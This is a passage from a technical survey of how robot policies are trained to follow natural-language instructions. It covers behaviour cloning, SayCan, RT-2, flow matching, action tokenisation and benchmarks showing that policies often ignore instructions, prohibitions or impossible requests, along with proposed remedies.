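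*Shaping*, where the policy trains on the score itself, requires the most accurate reward model. It is safest when a person or simulator determines what counts as success and the reward model only estimates progress. Potential-based shaping can then keep errors in the estimate from changing which policy is best, but this protection is lost if the reward model also determines success.

In that case, Luo and colleagues recommend a check before training. The developer runs the initial policy, labels its attempts and compares the average score of each kind of failure with that of the attempts it could replace. In their studies, this took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. In all nine cases, the check correctly indicated whether wrong-object failures would increase. Like any ranking of sample behaviours, it covers only the kinds of failure someone has thought to label.

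## How a robot policy is trained to take instructions

A reward model can turn a sentence into a score, but a policy still has to learn from that score by trial and error. Most policies that take instructions learn mainly by behaviour cloning instead. Each recorded demonstration comes with a sentence, such as "put the mug on the shelf", and the policy receives this sentence as an input along with the camera images. Training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

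$$\sum_{(o_t,\,a_t,\,\ell)} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell),$$

where the sum covers every step of every demonstration. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the action the person took, given the observation and the instruction. A probability of 0.9 contributes −0.1 and a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6, so training mostly corrects the steps where the policy considered the person's action unlikely.

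The recorded action serves as the right answer, so the formula contains no reward. Someone may still have to judge which recordings to keep. In *RT-1*, for example, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained their policy only on successful episodes.

### Collecting demonstrations and labels

With behaviour cloning, people collect demonstrations instead of engineering a reward. For *BC-Z* (Jang, Irpan and colleagues, 2022), seven operators used virtual-reality controllers to record 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks on 12 robots. This took 125 hours of robot time, or about 17 seconds per demonstration.

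In 11,108 of these demonstrations, a person did the whole task. In the rest, the latest version of the policy attempted the task, and the operator took over when the policy was about to make a mistake. A cloned policy that drifts off course can reach situations that no perfect demonstration contains, and it learns from the corrections how to recover. For the same total number of episodes, including corrections improved performance substantially.

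Later datasets were much larger. RT-1 used about 130,000 demonstrations, collected with 13 robots over 17 months and covering more than 700 instructions. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) trained *π0* on about 10,000 hours of their own demonstrations as well as public data. The labels included task names and descriptions of segments that typically lasted about two seconds.

Labelling robot recordings can take less work than making them. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, had people use a simulated robot arm to play with whatever was on a table, without assigned tasks. A computer cut the recordings into clips of one to two seconds and treated the last frame of each clip as a picture of its goal. For less than 1% of the data, annotators watched a clip and wrote an instruction that would have led to what the arm did.

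One encoder turned goal pictures into lists of numbers, another did the same for sentences, and a single policy learned to act on either. The policy could therefore learn most of its motor control from clips without sentences. It succeeded in 68.6% of attempts when instructed in words, about the same as a policy given goal pictures (66.4%). A policy trained on 100 labelled demonstrations of each of the 18 test tasks succeeded in only 20.0%. When Lynch and Sermanet cut the play data to the same size, the policy trained on it still succeeded in 47.1%, so the variety of the play data helped as well as the amount.

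### Planning with a language model

Policies like BC-Z's learn short commands. A request such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" requires a plan, and a language model may propose a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, addressed this with a system called SayCan. It has a list of 551 skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge", and scores each skill $k$ by

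$$\text{score}(k) = p(\ell_k \mid i)\; p(\text{success} \mid s, \ell_k).$$

The first factor is the probability, according to a language model, that the description $\ell_k$ is the right next step for the request $i$. The second is the probability that the skill will succeed from the current state $s$.

Suppose a robot is asked to "put the mug on the shelf" but can see no mug, only a sponge in front of it. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

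| Skill | Language model's probability | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mug | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find the mug | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Put the mug on the shelf | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

The language model alone would choose to pick up the mug, but finding the mug first has the highest combined score. After the robot finds it, SayCan adds "find the mug" to the language model's text and scores every skill again. It repeats this after each skill until "done" scores highest.

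SayCan uses reinforcement learning to estimate each skill's chance of success. If a robot receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, without discounting, its expected total reward equals its probability of success. Ahn and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict that total for each skill, using the MT-Opt method of Kalashnikov and colleagues. They found that cloned policies carried out the skills better than policies trained by reinforcement learning, so SayCan uses cloned policies to move the robot and the network trained on the sparse reward to estimate success.

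In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of 101 requests, compared with 67% when it ignored the chance of success. When Ahn and colleagues gave the full requests directly to a cloned policy, it completed none of them. SayCan can use only the skills on its list, and the language model's knowledge helps it choose a skill but does not help the policy recognise an unfamiliar mug or work out how to move.

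### From RT-1 to RT-2

RT-1 is a single network of 35 million parameters that takes in six recent images and an instruction. A pretrained sentence encoder turns the instruction into numbers, which rescale and shift the features inside the image-processing network, so the instruction can influence which details the network extracts from the images. RT-1 outputs 11 values three times a second: seven for the arm and gripper, three for the wheeled base, and one to choose between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. To keep up this rate, the network had to run in under 100 milliseconds, which limited its size.

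RT-1's image network had learned from labelled photographs and its sentence encoder from text, so the policy learned which words went with which objects only from the robot data. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) instead started from vision-language models that had already learned this from images and text on the web.

A VLM produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or another symbol from a fixed vocabulary. RT-2 also represents motor commands as tokens. It divides the range of each movement into 256 equal bins and uses one token for each bin. For example, if the hand can move between −5 and 5 cm along an axis in one step, each bin is about 0.4 mm wide. The model receives an image and a question about what the robot should do to carry out the instruction, and outputs a string of numbers for the hand's movement, its rotation and the gripper.

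This requires no new network parts, so the same model can be trained on robot data and web data together. Brohan and colleagues found that policies trained on both generalised better than policies trained on robot data alone. During robot tasks, the software restricts the model to valid action tokens so that it can't answer with a sentence. The largest version has 55 billion parameters and, running on remote servers, produced only one to three commands a second.

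### One step of a current policy

π0.7, the five-billion-parameter policy described earlier, keeps the pretrained VLM but adds a separate network to produce motion. The VLM, called the *backbone*, has about four billion parameters. The additional network, called the *action expert*, has 860 million. When the policy receives "put the mug on the shelf", one step goes as follows.

1. A vision encoder converts the camera images into tokens, here meaning lists of numbers that represent parts of the images. It can include up to six past frames from each camera, one second apart, without increasing the number of tokens.
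2. The words of the prompt become tokens too, as do the robot's joint positions.
3. The backbone processes these tokens through many layers. In each layer, an operation called *attention* lets tokens draw information from others, so the token for "mug" can draw on the part of the image that shows one.
4. The action expert draws on the backbone's results and produces the next action chunk.

In π0.7, word tokens can use information from image tokens, but not the other way round. This means the instruction does not change how the network encodes the image, unlike in RT-1. The instruction affects the robot's motion through the word tokens, which the action expert also uses.

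### Flow matching

The action expert starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into commands. Black and colleagues introduced this design in π0, using a method called *flow matching*. During training, a computer takes a recorded chunk $A$, generates random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size, and mixes them:

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\tau$ is a number between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the recorded motion). The expert sees only the mixture, the value of $\tau$ and the backbone's results. It learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded motion by minimising

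$$\big\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, o, \ell) - (A - \varepsilon)\big\rVert^2.$$

Black and colleagues print the difference as $\varepsilon - A$, but their rule for producing actions requires the sign used here.

To act, the expert starts from fresh noise and repeatedly moves a small distance in the predicted direction:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^\tau + \delta\, v_\theta(A^\tau, o, \ell).$$

For example, if one number in the chunk starts as noise at −0.4 and the right command is 0.8, the direction is 1.2. π0.7 takes five steps, so $\delta = 0.2$ and each step adds 0.24, which brings the number to 0.8 after the fifth step. A real expert has to estimate the direction, and its estimate can change from step to step.

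Starting from noise is useful because a task often has several good solutions. Suppose half of the demonstrations carry the mug around the left side of a vase and half around the right. A network trained to predict a single path by minimising squared error would output their average, which runs into the vase. Flow matching can produce either path, depending on the initial noise. Ai and colleagues note that its loss optimises an approximate lower bound on the log probability in the first formula, rather than the exact log probability.

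The method is also fast because the backbone processes the images and words once per chunk, and only the smaller action expert repeats its calculation at each step.

### Actions as compressed tokens

RT-2's bins work poorly for fast, precise motion. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a two-armed robot with 14 values per command and 50 commands a second needs 700 tokens for one second of motion. The model learns very little from most of these tokens, because a joint barely moves in a fiftieth of a second and copying an earlier token usually predicts the next one.

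In one demonstration, a small model had to draw a smooth curve through four points. As the same curve was described with more and more points, up to 800, the model's errors grew until it just repeated the first value.

Their solution, also called FAST, compresses each chunk before training. It rescales the commands to a standard range, then applies the *discrete cosine transform*, which is also used in JPEG image compression. The transform describes each joint's path as a sum of cosine waves. Slow waves capture the overall shape of the path, and fast waves capture abrupt changes. For example, if a joint moves from one position to another along half a cosine wave, its path can be described by one wave instead of 50 separate values.

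The method then rounds the size of each wave, so most become zero. Finally, *byte-pair encoding*, a technique from language models, replaces each common combination of numbers with a single token. The slowest waves come first, so the model predicts the general shape of the motion before the details.

| Robot data | Values per command | Commands per second | Tokens per second of motion with bins | With FAST |
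|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

Policies trained with simple bins made no progress at clearing a table or folding shirts, while those trained with FAST learned both. A version of π0 that used FAST tokens also performed as well overall as the flow-matching version, with a fifth of the GPU training time.

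However, it was much slower to run, taking about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of motion, compared with 100 for flow matching on the same graphics processor. It had to generate 30 to 60 tokens one after another, each using the full two-billion-parameter language model, while the flow-matching version took ten steps with a 300-million-parameter expert. *FASTer* (2025) reduces this delay by learning a more compact set of tokens and generating them in blocks. *ActionPiece* (2026) describes several other schemes that learn their tokens from data.

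### Protecting the backbone during training

The action expert starts with random weights, so its early predictions are poor. Training normally corrects a network by sending *gradients*, which indicate how to change each weight, back from the output. If gradients from an untrained expert reach the backbone, they can disrupt what it learned from the web. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. They trained π0 without protecting the backbone from these gradients, then told the robot to put a spoon in a bin. It picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

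Freezing the backbone would protect it, but VLMs are usually trained on little or no robot data, so a frozen one may not represent the details the expert needs. In tests on real robots, a frozen backbone scored 0%.

Their solution, *knowledge insulation*, trains the two parts on the same demonstrations in different ways. The backbone learns to predict FAST tokens, while the action expert learns to produce continuous commands by flow matching. The expert can use the backbone's results, but its gradients stop before they reach the backbone. In an attention layer, the expert receives

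$$E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a,$$

where $V_b$ and $V_a$ are information from the backbone's tokens and the expert's own tokens, and $P_{ab}$ and $P_{aa}$ are the weights that attention gives them. The operator $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", leaves the numbers unchanged but makes training treat them as fixed. A similar block applies where the backbone's tokens influence the attention weights.

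The backbone also continues to train on captions and questions about images. The expert has no access to the FAST tokens because, as *π0.5* explains, they encode the same motion it must predict. At run time the robot needs only the expert's commands, so it doesn't have to generate action tokens, which is slow.

On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as Driess and colleagues' policy to reach similar performance. The saving in steps outweighed the roughly 20% of extra computation that training both outputs requires. Stopping the gradients also improved how well the policy followed instructions, but policies trained without stopping them could follow instructions well too when the training included general image and text data. Driess and colleagues describe their own policy's language following as "still far from perfect".

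Results from another model, NEO-VLA, support using general data but complicate the case against freezing the backbone. According to 凤凰网's *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model lost its ability to understand text when it trained only on robot actions, and succeeded in 10.7% of simulated trials in altered scenes. With general data mixed in, it kept that ability and succeeded in 69.4%. But it also scored 90.9% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, with its backbone frozen. Whether freezing works may therefore depend on the backbone and on how hard the tasks are.

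Developers still combine discrete and continuous actions. Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a policy trained first on discrete action tokens and then with flow matching, using 15,060 hours of recordings from 12 kinds of robot.

### Why sentences might help with new tasks

Kalashnikov and colleagues trained a policy for 12 tasks, each identified by a separate number. These numbers don't show how the tasks are related, and a thirteenth task would need a number the policy had never used. But sentences share words, so demonstrations of "put the mug on the shelf", "put the bowl in the sink" and "put the bowl on the shelf" also cover every word of "put the mug in the sink". Ten verbs and 20 objects make 200 combinations, many of which might not need their own demonstrations.

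BC-Z tested this idea. Its training tasks used two separate sets of objects, and most of the test tasks combined objects or actions that had never appeared together in training. The policy received each instruction as 512 numbers from a pretrained sentence encoder, which gives similar sentences similar numbers. The policy succeeded at some of these test tasks, though far from reliably.

Pretraining can also help a policy follow instructions containing words that the robot data lack. The data may include "close the door" but not "shut the door", while a language model has learned from ordinary text that the two are similar. In Lynch and Sermanet's experiments, a pretrained sentence encoder raised success on instructions with unfamiliar synonyms from 37.6% to 60.2%. The tasks themselves were familiar, so this shows only that the robot could follow more ways of asking for them.

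A VLM adds a connection between words and images. A robot whose VLM was trained on thousands of captioned photographs of tin cups might pick one up on request after practising only with mugs. RT-2 could move objects to particular numbers or icons, even though its robot data contained no such instructions. But web data do not show how to control a gripper, and Brohan and colleagues acknowledge that RT-2's physical skills remained limited to those in the robot data. A pretrained model may be able to identify a jar and interpret "unscrew" but not produce the motion that turns the lid.

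All of these arguments assume that the policy learns to use the instruction, which the training objective does not guarantee. Suppose that in one kitchen the mug goes to the shelf in half the demonstrations and to the sink in the other half. Where the paths separate, a policy that ignores the instruction can do no better than give each direction a probability of one half, for an average log probability of −0.69. A policy that uses the instruction can approach 0, so training favours it. If the mug goes to the shelf in every demonstration, the image alone is enough to predict the motion, so both policies can approach 0 and training does not favour the one that uses the instruction.

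## When the policy ignores the instruction

If each scene in the training data appears with only one task, such as a kitchen where the robot always puts the mug on the shelf, a policy can match the demonstrations without using the instructions. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chest of drawers, where the most likely task is to open a drawer. A robot trained on such data appears to follow instructions until someone asks it to do something else with the chest.

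### Two kitchens and two tasks

Suppose operators record demonstrations in a blue kitchen and a white kitchen. Each has a mug, a shelf and a sink, and the two instructions are "put the mug on the shelf" and "put the mug in the sink". In the confounded dataset, the operators always put the mug on the shelf in the blue kitchen and in the sink in the white kitchen. In the crossed dataset, they do each task equally often in each kitchen.

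The *conditional mutual information* between the action $A$ and the instruction $L$, given the observation $O$, measures how much the sentence adds to the image:

$$I(A;L\mid O)=H(L\mid O)-H(L\mid A,O)\le H(L\mid O).$$

Suppose someone has seen only the opening image. $H(L\mid O)$ is their uncertainty, in bits, about which instruction the operator received. $H(L\mid A,O)$ is the uncertainty that remains after they also watch the motion. In this example the motion always reveals the task, so the second term is zero.

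| Data | Blue kitchen | White kitchen | Information the sentence adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | Always the shelf | Always the sink | 0 bits |
| Mostly confounded | 90% shelf, 10% sink | 10% shelf, 90% sink | 0.47 bits |
| Crossed | Half and half | Half and half | 1 bit |

The confounded data can look well labelled because the sentence matches the motion in every recording. Across the dataset, the sentence gives one bit of information about the motion, but the policy can get the same bit from the kitchen.

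These data therefore do not determine whether the policy will follow the words or the colour of the walls when someone asks for the sink in the blue kitchen. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Vision Overrides Language* that the image may dominate partly because a policy typically receives hundreds or thousands of image tokens and only dozens of word tokens.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe the same problem with Bayes' rule:

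$$\pi(a\mid o,\ell)=p(a\mid o)\,\frac{p(\ell\mid a,o)}{p(\ell\mid o)}.$$

The first factor, the habit, is the probability of an action in this scene before taking the instruction into account. The fraction adjusts that probability for the instruction. In the crossed data, the habit gives the shelf a probability of 0.5. If the instruction names the shelf, the fraction is 1/0.5 = 2 for the shelf motion and 0 for the sink motion, so the policy should choose the shelf with certainty. In the confounded data, only one instruction is ever given in the blue kitchen, so its probability is 1 whether or not we condition on the action. The fraction is therefore 1, which leaves the habit unchanged.

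Widely used datasets are closer to the confounded case. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates that $H(L\mid O)$ is 0.88 bits for LIBERO's four main groups of simulated tasks, treating different wordings of a task as one instruction. This is equivalent to fewer than two equally likely tasks per scene. Nearly all of the entropy comes from LIBERO-Goal, a group in which ten tasks share a scene.

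### Taking the words away

A direct test is to train a policy without instructions. Lian and colleagues did this on 24 tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa simulator, with 50 trials of each. The policy succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions.

That result shows that the benchmark hardly requires language, but a policy trained with instructions might still use them. Fang and colleagues tested this by removing the instructions at run time from policies trained with them. The two experiments gave very similar results on LIBERO-Goal.

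| LIBERO group | Lian and colleagues' policy, trained with words | Trained without words | π0.5 with words | π0.5 with the words removed at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 98.8% | 68.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 92.4% | 71.6% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 98.0% | 10.2% |

Choosing at random among LIBERO-Goal's ten tasks would succeed about 10% of the time, so both policies were guessing when they had no instruction. In the other groups, the task was usually clear from the scene, though the policies differed in how much they relied on the scene. Averaged over the four groups, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of trials without instructions, but π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 18.5%. It is unclear how much of π0's drop came from its use of the instruction and how much came from an empty instruction disrupting the policy.

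Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the arm made nearly the same movement. When they replaced the bottle of dressing with a can of soup, the arm reached for the can, and when they removed the bottle, it closed its gripper on air. These examples come from one task, but they suggest that the policy was also partly ignoring the image and replaying a memorised path. Larger trials also suggest this, as OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once an object had moved more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 did so beyond about 0.4.

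### New instructions in familiar scenes

A nonsense instruction has no right answer, so carrying on with the usual task is arguably a reasonable guess. A feasible new instruction is a fairer test. For their benchmark LIBERO-CF (short for "counterfactual"), Fang and colleagues wrote 50 of these for existing LIBERO scenes, often naming an object that had only been part of the background during training. They recorded whether the gripper touched the named object, whether the robot finished the new task, and whether it did the old task instead.

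| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Some new tasks may have been too hard, since 15 involved objects absent from the fine-tuning data, but that doesn't explain why the robots so often completed the old task. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from one group of scenes and kept the new instructions unchanged, average success on the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%, so the policies had been capable of more than they did with that object in view.

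Self-driving systems that take spoken requests have the same weakness. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave each system two opposite instructions from an identical starting point, such as turning left and going straight on. A car that always turns left follows half of these instructions and so looks partly competent, but it never completes both in a pair. Among the main systems tested in simulation, 93.2% of successful runs were paired with a failure on the opposite instruction. In reconstructed real scenes, the system Alpamayo 1.5 had a perfect safety score but completed no pairs.

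### Words used as task codes

Crossing the tasks removes the shortcut but does not ensure that the policy learns what the words mean. Replacing each sentence with a serial number would leave the mutual information unchanged. RoboFollow was built to distinguish policies that understand instructions from those that only match each sentence to a task. Its 75 training tasks share six starting set-ups, which gives 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task per scene, equivalent to about 14 equally likely tasks. Guo and colleagues trained nine policies on 50 demonstrations of each task, then tested them at four levels. They scored *intent*, such as whether the robot went for the right object, separately from whether it carried out the movement.

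| Test | π0.5, correct intent | π0.5 with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Same layouts and instructions as in training | 92% | 15% |
| Objects swapped, same instructions | 56% | 8% |
| Same layouts, familiar words in new combinations | 39% | 14% |
| Both changes | 36% | 12% |

These figures are averages over four families of scenes. The low scores with an empty instruction show that the policy used the words. But it seems to have used them largely as codes for memorised motions, because swapping two objects was enough to mislead it. In the scenes about spatial relations, π0 fell from 98% to 0%. If the red block was always on the left in training, the data confound the word "red" with that position, even though they cross the tasks.

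Guo and colleagues tested whether the vision-language model inside π0.5 understood what it saw and whether the robot acted on that understanding. After robot training, the model correctly answered only three of twenty questions about the objects, colours and positions in one scene. Even in episodes that depended on something it had answered correctly, the robot did the wrong thing about half the time, though three questions are too few for that figure to be reliable.

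Tests of a stronger model gave clearer evidence of a second fault, a failure to turn understanding into action. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 19 of the 20 questions correctly before robot training. A policy built on it chose correctly 68% of the time in familiar layouts, but only 6% of the time after objects were swapped. Adding questions about images to the robot training data, which should help preserve the model's understanding, did not improve the 6% figure.

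The *LIBERO-Para* benchmark keeps the LIBERO-Goal scenes and tasks and changes only the wording of the instructions. Its results seem at first to contradict the finding that policies ignore language. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 870 of the benchmark's 4,092 episodes reword the action, 259 the object and the rest both. 机器之心's *反击VLA中「L」无用论* (2026), a Chinese press report on that paper, gives the success rates. SmolVLA, a small policy, fell from 72.0% with the original wording to 4.5% with new wording, and VLA-Adapter fell from 98.2% to 46.8%. π0.5, which had far more varied training, succeeded 73.6% of the time with new wording.

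The two findings fit together if policies learn sentences as codes for tasks. When the scene alone identifies the task, the policy doesn't need the code, so any string works. LIBERO-Goal does require the code, and a paraphrase is one the policy has not seen. The information is not entirely lost, however. In one experiment on VLA-Adapter, the researchers replaced the paraphrase's internal features with those of the original sentence just before the last stage of the action network, and success rose from 60% to 96%. The paraphrase had shifted the features somewhat, and the action network had responded too strongly to the shift.

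Their fix uses a frozen text encoder that processes only the words, and retrains the action network to use the encoder's output. After training on the original wording alone, VLA-Adapter reached 70.9% on the paraphrases and SmolVLA reached 49.1%, but π0.5 gained only two points.

Robustness to wording is also separate from robustness to visual change. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success on LIBERO-Para ranged from 51% to 82% across models, and the model most robust to altered scenes ranked fourth on this test.

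### How much the remedies recover

There are remedies that change the data, the training objective or the way the robot chooses its actions.

| Remedy | Test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two demonstrations of each neglected task | Four tasks on a real arm | 3 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Counterfactual labels | Handling objects on a real arm, with distractors | – | About double |
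| Guidance with a vision-only policy | LIBERO-CF, π0.5 | 13.2% | 21.7% |
| LangForce's training objective | SimplerEnv, four simulated tasks | 55.2% | 66.5% |

Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task in a scene and varied the number for two others. With no demonstrations of the other two, the instruction adds 0 bits of information about which task is meant. One demonstration of each raises this to 0.53 bits, and two raise it to 0.82, out of a possible 1.58 for three equally common tasks. Success on the two neglected tasks rose from 3 to 8 to 22 of 40 trials. The extra demonstrations also taught the robot the motions, so better use of language may account for only part of the gain. Still, four extra recordings take little effort, and Lian and colleagues recommend that people collecting new data prioritize scenes where several tasks are possible.

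*Counterfactual labelling* adds alternative tasks to existing data. Glossop and colleagues had a vision-language model examine a frame from a recording and propose another task the robot could have done from there. If the recording shows corn going into a pot and there is also a plate on the table, the new instruction might be "put the corn on the plate". The model also proposes a simple command, such as "move the corn to the plate", and a separate policy that is good at simple commands generates the motion. Training then pairs the same image with several instructions and motions.

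If $C$ is the simple command, the method raises a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(A;L\mid O)\ge H(C\mid O)-H(C\mid L,O).$$

The first term grows when the same image appears with many different commands, and the second stays small when each instruction clearly implies one command. Four equally common commands, each with its own instruction, would guarantee 2 bits.

Eleven people judged a sample of the generated labels and found about 70% of the counterfactual ones correct. Many of the errors were motions that would probably end in a collision. Training on the labels still raised success by 27 percentage points over a policy trained without them, on 27 navigation instructions in an office, a kitchen and a park. In the arm experiments, the labels helped only when other objects were present, and both policies did about equally well when there was a single plausible target.

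*Guidance* leaves the trained policy alone and exaggerates the effect of the instruction at run time. Fang and colleagues compute one action chunk with the instruction and one from the image alone, then combine them:

$$a = a_{\text{image}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{instructed}} - a_{\text{image}}).$$

Suppose the instruction names the sink, but the habitual target is the shelf. The vision-only policy would move the hand 2 cm towards the shelf, and the instructed policy would move it 1 cm the same way, so the instruction shifts the motion by 1 cm. Multiplying that shift by $\omega = 1.5$ still leaves the hand moving 0.5 cm towards the shelf, while $\omega = 3$ moves it 1 cm towards the sink. Too large a value makes the motion inaccurate. On LIBERO-CF, guidance with a separately trained vision-only policy cut the rate at which π0.5 completed the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%, but many of the attempts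 that no longer completed the old task failed at the new one too. Computing both chunks took about 133 milliseconds instead of 80.

LangForce builds a similar comparison into training. It adds 64 learned tokens to the vision-language model, and only these pass information to the action network. In one pass the tokens come before the instruction, so they can draw only on the image. In the other they come after it and can draw on both. Besides predicting the recorded motion, training rewards tokens that make the instruction easier to predict than it is from the image alone:

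$$\log p(\ell\mid a,o)-\log p(\ell\mid o).$$

This quantity is zero when the action gives no information about the instruction beyond what the scene provides. On SimplerEnv, the new tokens alone raised the success rate from 55.2% to 57.5%, so most of the improvement came from the objective. In 120 real-world trials with four vegetables, success rose from 59% to 81%.

Neither guidance nor LangForce solved RoboFollow. Guidance with $\omega = 1.2$ reduced π0.5's correct choices in familiar layouts from 94% to 56%. Guo and colleagues attribute this drop to the vision-only prediction, which is a guess when a scene has 16 possible tasks, so subtracting it adds noise. In a confounded scene, the prediction is a stable habit that can be subtracted. LangForce did no better than its base policy when objects were swapped, and did worse with new combinations of words. Both methods strengthen the link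 between sentence and motion, which doesn't help if the policy has learned the wrong link. Guo and colleagues suspect that more varied layouts would help but have not tested this. They also note reports of stronger instruction following in π0.7, whose training data and prompts are more diverse.

### Prohibitions, corrections and impossible requests

A person who supervises a robot through language needs to be able to forbid actions, change the task, and have the robot decline impossible tasks. All of these require the instruction to change the robot's actions in the right way.

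Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, tested prohibitions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". In simulation, π0.5 succeeded on 92.8% of ordinary instructions and 2.6% of negated ones. On a real arm doing five household tasks, the figures were 91.6% and 12.4%. A policy that ignored the words would do better on the negated instructions, since choosing at random among a hamburger, fries and chips would respect the prohibition two times out of three. The policy probably goes to whatever the sentence names, because the named object was always the target in its training, so forbidding a knife could make the robot more likely to pick it up.

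This fault is fairly easy to repair for prohibitions that developers anticipate. Training on demonstrations of negated instructions raised π0.5's success on them to 88.6%. Li and colleagues got almost the same result, 88.5%, without new demonstrations. They inserted small trainable layers that make the internal effect of "any food except the chips" resemble that of an instruction naming an allowed food, such as the hamburger. Success on the real arm rose to 88.8%, and performance on ordinary instructions fell only slightly. But the method adapts a policy to a chosen set of prohibitions, so these results do not show that the policy would follow a new one. Having a separate model rewrite each prohibition as a positive command worked less well, at 55.7%, and spoiled some ordinary instructions.

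Corrections during a task may be harder still, and most of these tests don't cover them because they keep one instruction for the whole attempt. Once the arm has carried the mug halfway to the shelf, the image shows which task is under way, so $H(L\mid O)$ falls towards zero even if the data were crossed at the start. Unless some training examples change course at that point, the policy can fit the data without learning to change direction when told "no, the sink". Counterfactual labels could help, because the alternative motions branch off in the middle of a recording.

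*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests impossible requests by altering LIBERO instructions so that they contradict themselves, name an absent object, describe the scene wrongly or ask for something physically infeasible. It evaluates eight policies on 1,413 such cases. π0.5 completed the original task in 77.2% of these runs, compared with 94.5% when the instruction was valid. With self-contradictory instructions, the rate fell only from 95.0% to 93.8%. The original task might sometimes be a sensible reading of a muddled request, but a robot that completes it without asking gives its user no sign that the request was faulty.

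Hou and colleagues examined cases where a policy completed the valid version of a task but failed the impossible one. On average, the arm still made 59% to 74% of its usual approach to the original object, depending on the policy, and its movements were only 13% to 37% smaller. They call this *Failed Persistence*. Because these failures were not refusals, a safety test that counts every uncompleted task as a refusal would overstate how safe the robot is. Hou and colleagues also point to separate benchmarks for dangerous requests (HazardArena) and for safety violations that a successful outcome can hide (SafeVLA-Bench).

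Prompting the policy to check the request first, and to hold still if something was wrong, did not reliably help. With π0-FAST, the prompt reduced completion of the original task by 21 percentage points on impossible requests but by 39 on valid ones, so it mostly disrupted the policy. An emergency stop should therefore bypass the policy.

These policies output only motor commands, so they can reject an instruction only by keeping still. Hou and colleagues describe a 2025 method that trains a policy to detect a false premise and reply with a clarification or correction before it moves. But a robot that can decline an instruction may do so wrongly. *VLN-NF* (2026) studies robots that navigate to a named object, which may not exist. When the researchers simply added a "not found" action, the robot could give up before it had explored enough of the room to establish that the object was missing.

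## What words can and cannot convey to low-level control

Even a policy that always chooses the right task can handle a mug in the wrong way. The user might want the robot to grip the mug lightly, carry it slowly and set it down with the handle to the right. These details depend on motor commands that the robot computes many times a second. A sentence has limited influence over those commands because speech carries far less information per second than they do, some features of a movement are hard to put into words, and the policy may never have learned to connect the words with the details of its motion.

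### The rate of speech and the rate of motor commands

A two-armed robot might need 14 joint values per command and 50 commands a second. If each value is one of 256 levels, as in RT-2, it takes 8 bits to specify, which gives

$$14 \times 50 \times 8 = 5{,}600 \text{ bits per second}.$$

Coupé, Oh, Dediu and Pellegrino estimated the equivalent figure for speech in 2019. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a press release on their study, the 17 languages they examined carry 5 to 8 bits per syllable. Multiplying by the number of syllables people speak per second gives about 39 bits a second for every language. The raw motor commands therefore carry about 144 times as much information per second as speech. "Put the mug on the shelf" has six syllables, or roughly 30 to 48 bits, while ten seconds of commands contain 56,000 bits.

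This comparison exaggerates the problem, because 5,600 bits a second is an upper bound. A robot would reach it only if every joint value were equally likely at every step, regardless of earlier values. Real motion is smooth and largely predictable, so FAST needs only 53 tokens for a second of shirt folding. If each token carried 10 bits, that would be 530 bits a second, still about 14 times the rate of speech.

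The scene also determines much of the motion. The cameras show where the mug is and how far away the shelf is, so the instruction only has to specify what the scene doesn't determine, such as whether the mug goes to the shelf or the sink, which takes one bit.

Speech is therefore too slow for dictating a motion but fast enough for choosing one. People already seem to use it this way. Yu and colleagues point out that people tend to describe outcomes, such as "robot standing up", rather than details, such as "applying 15 Nm to hip motor".

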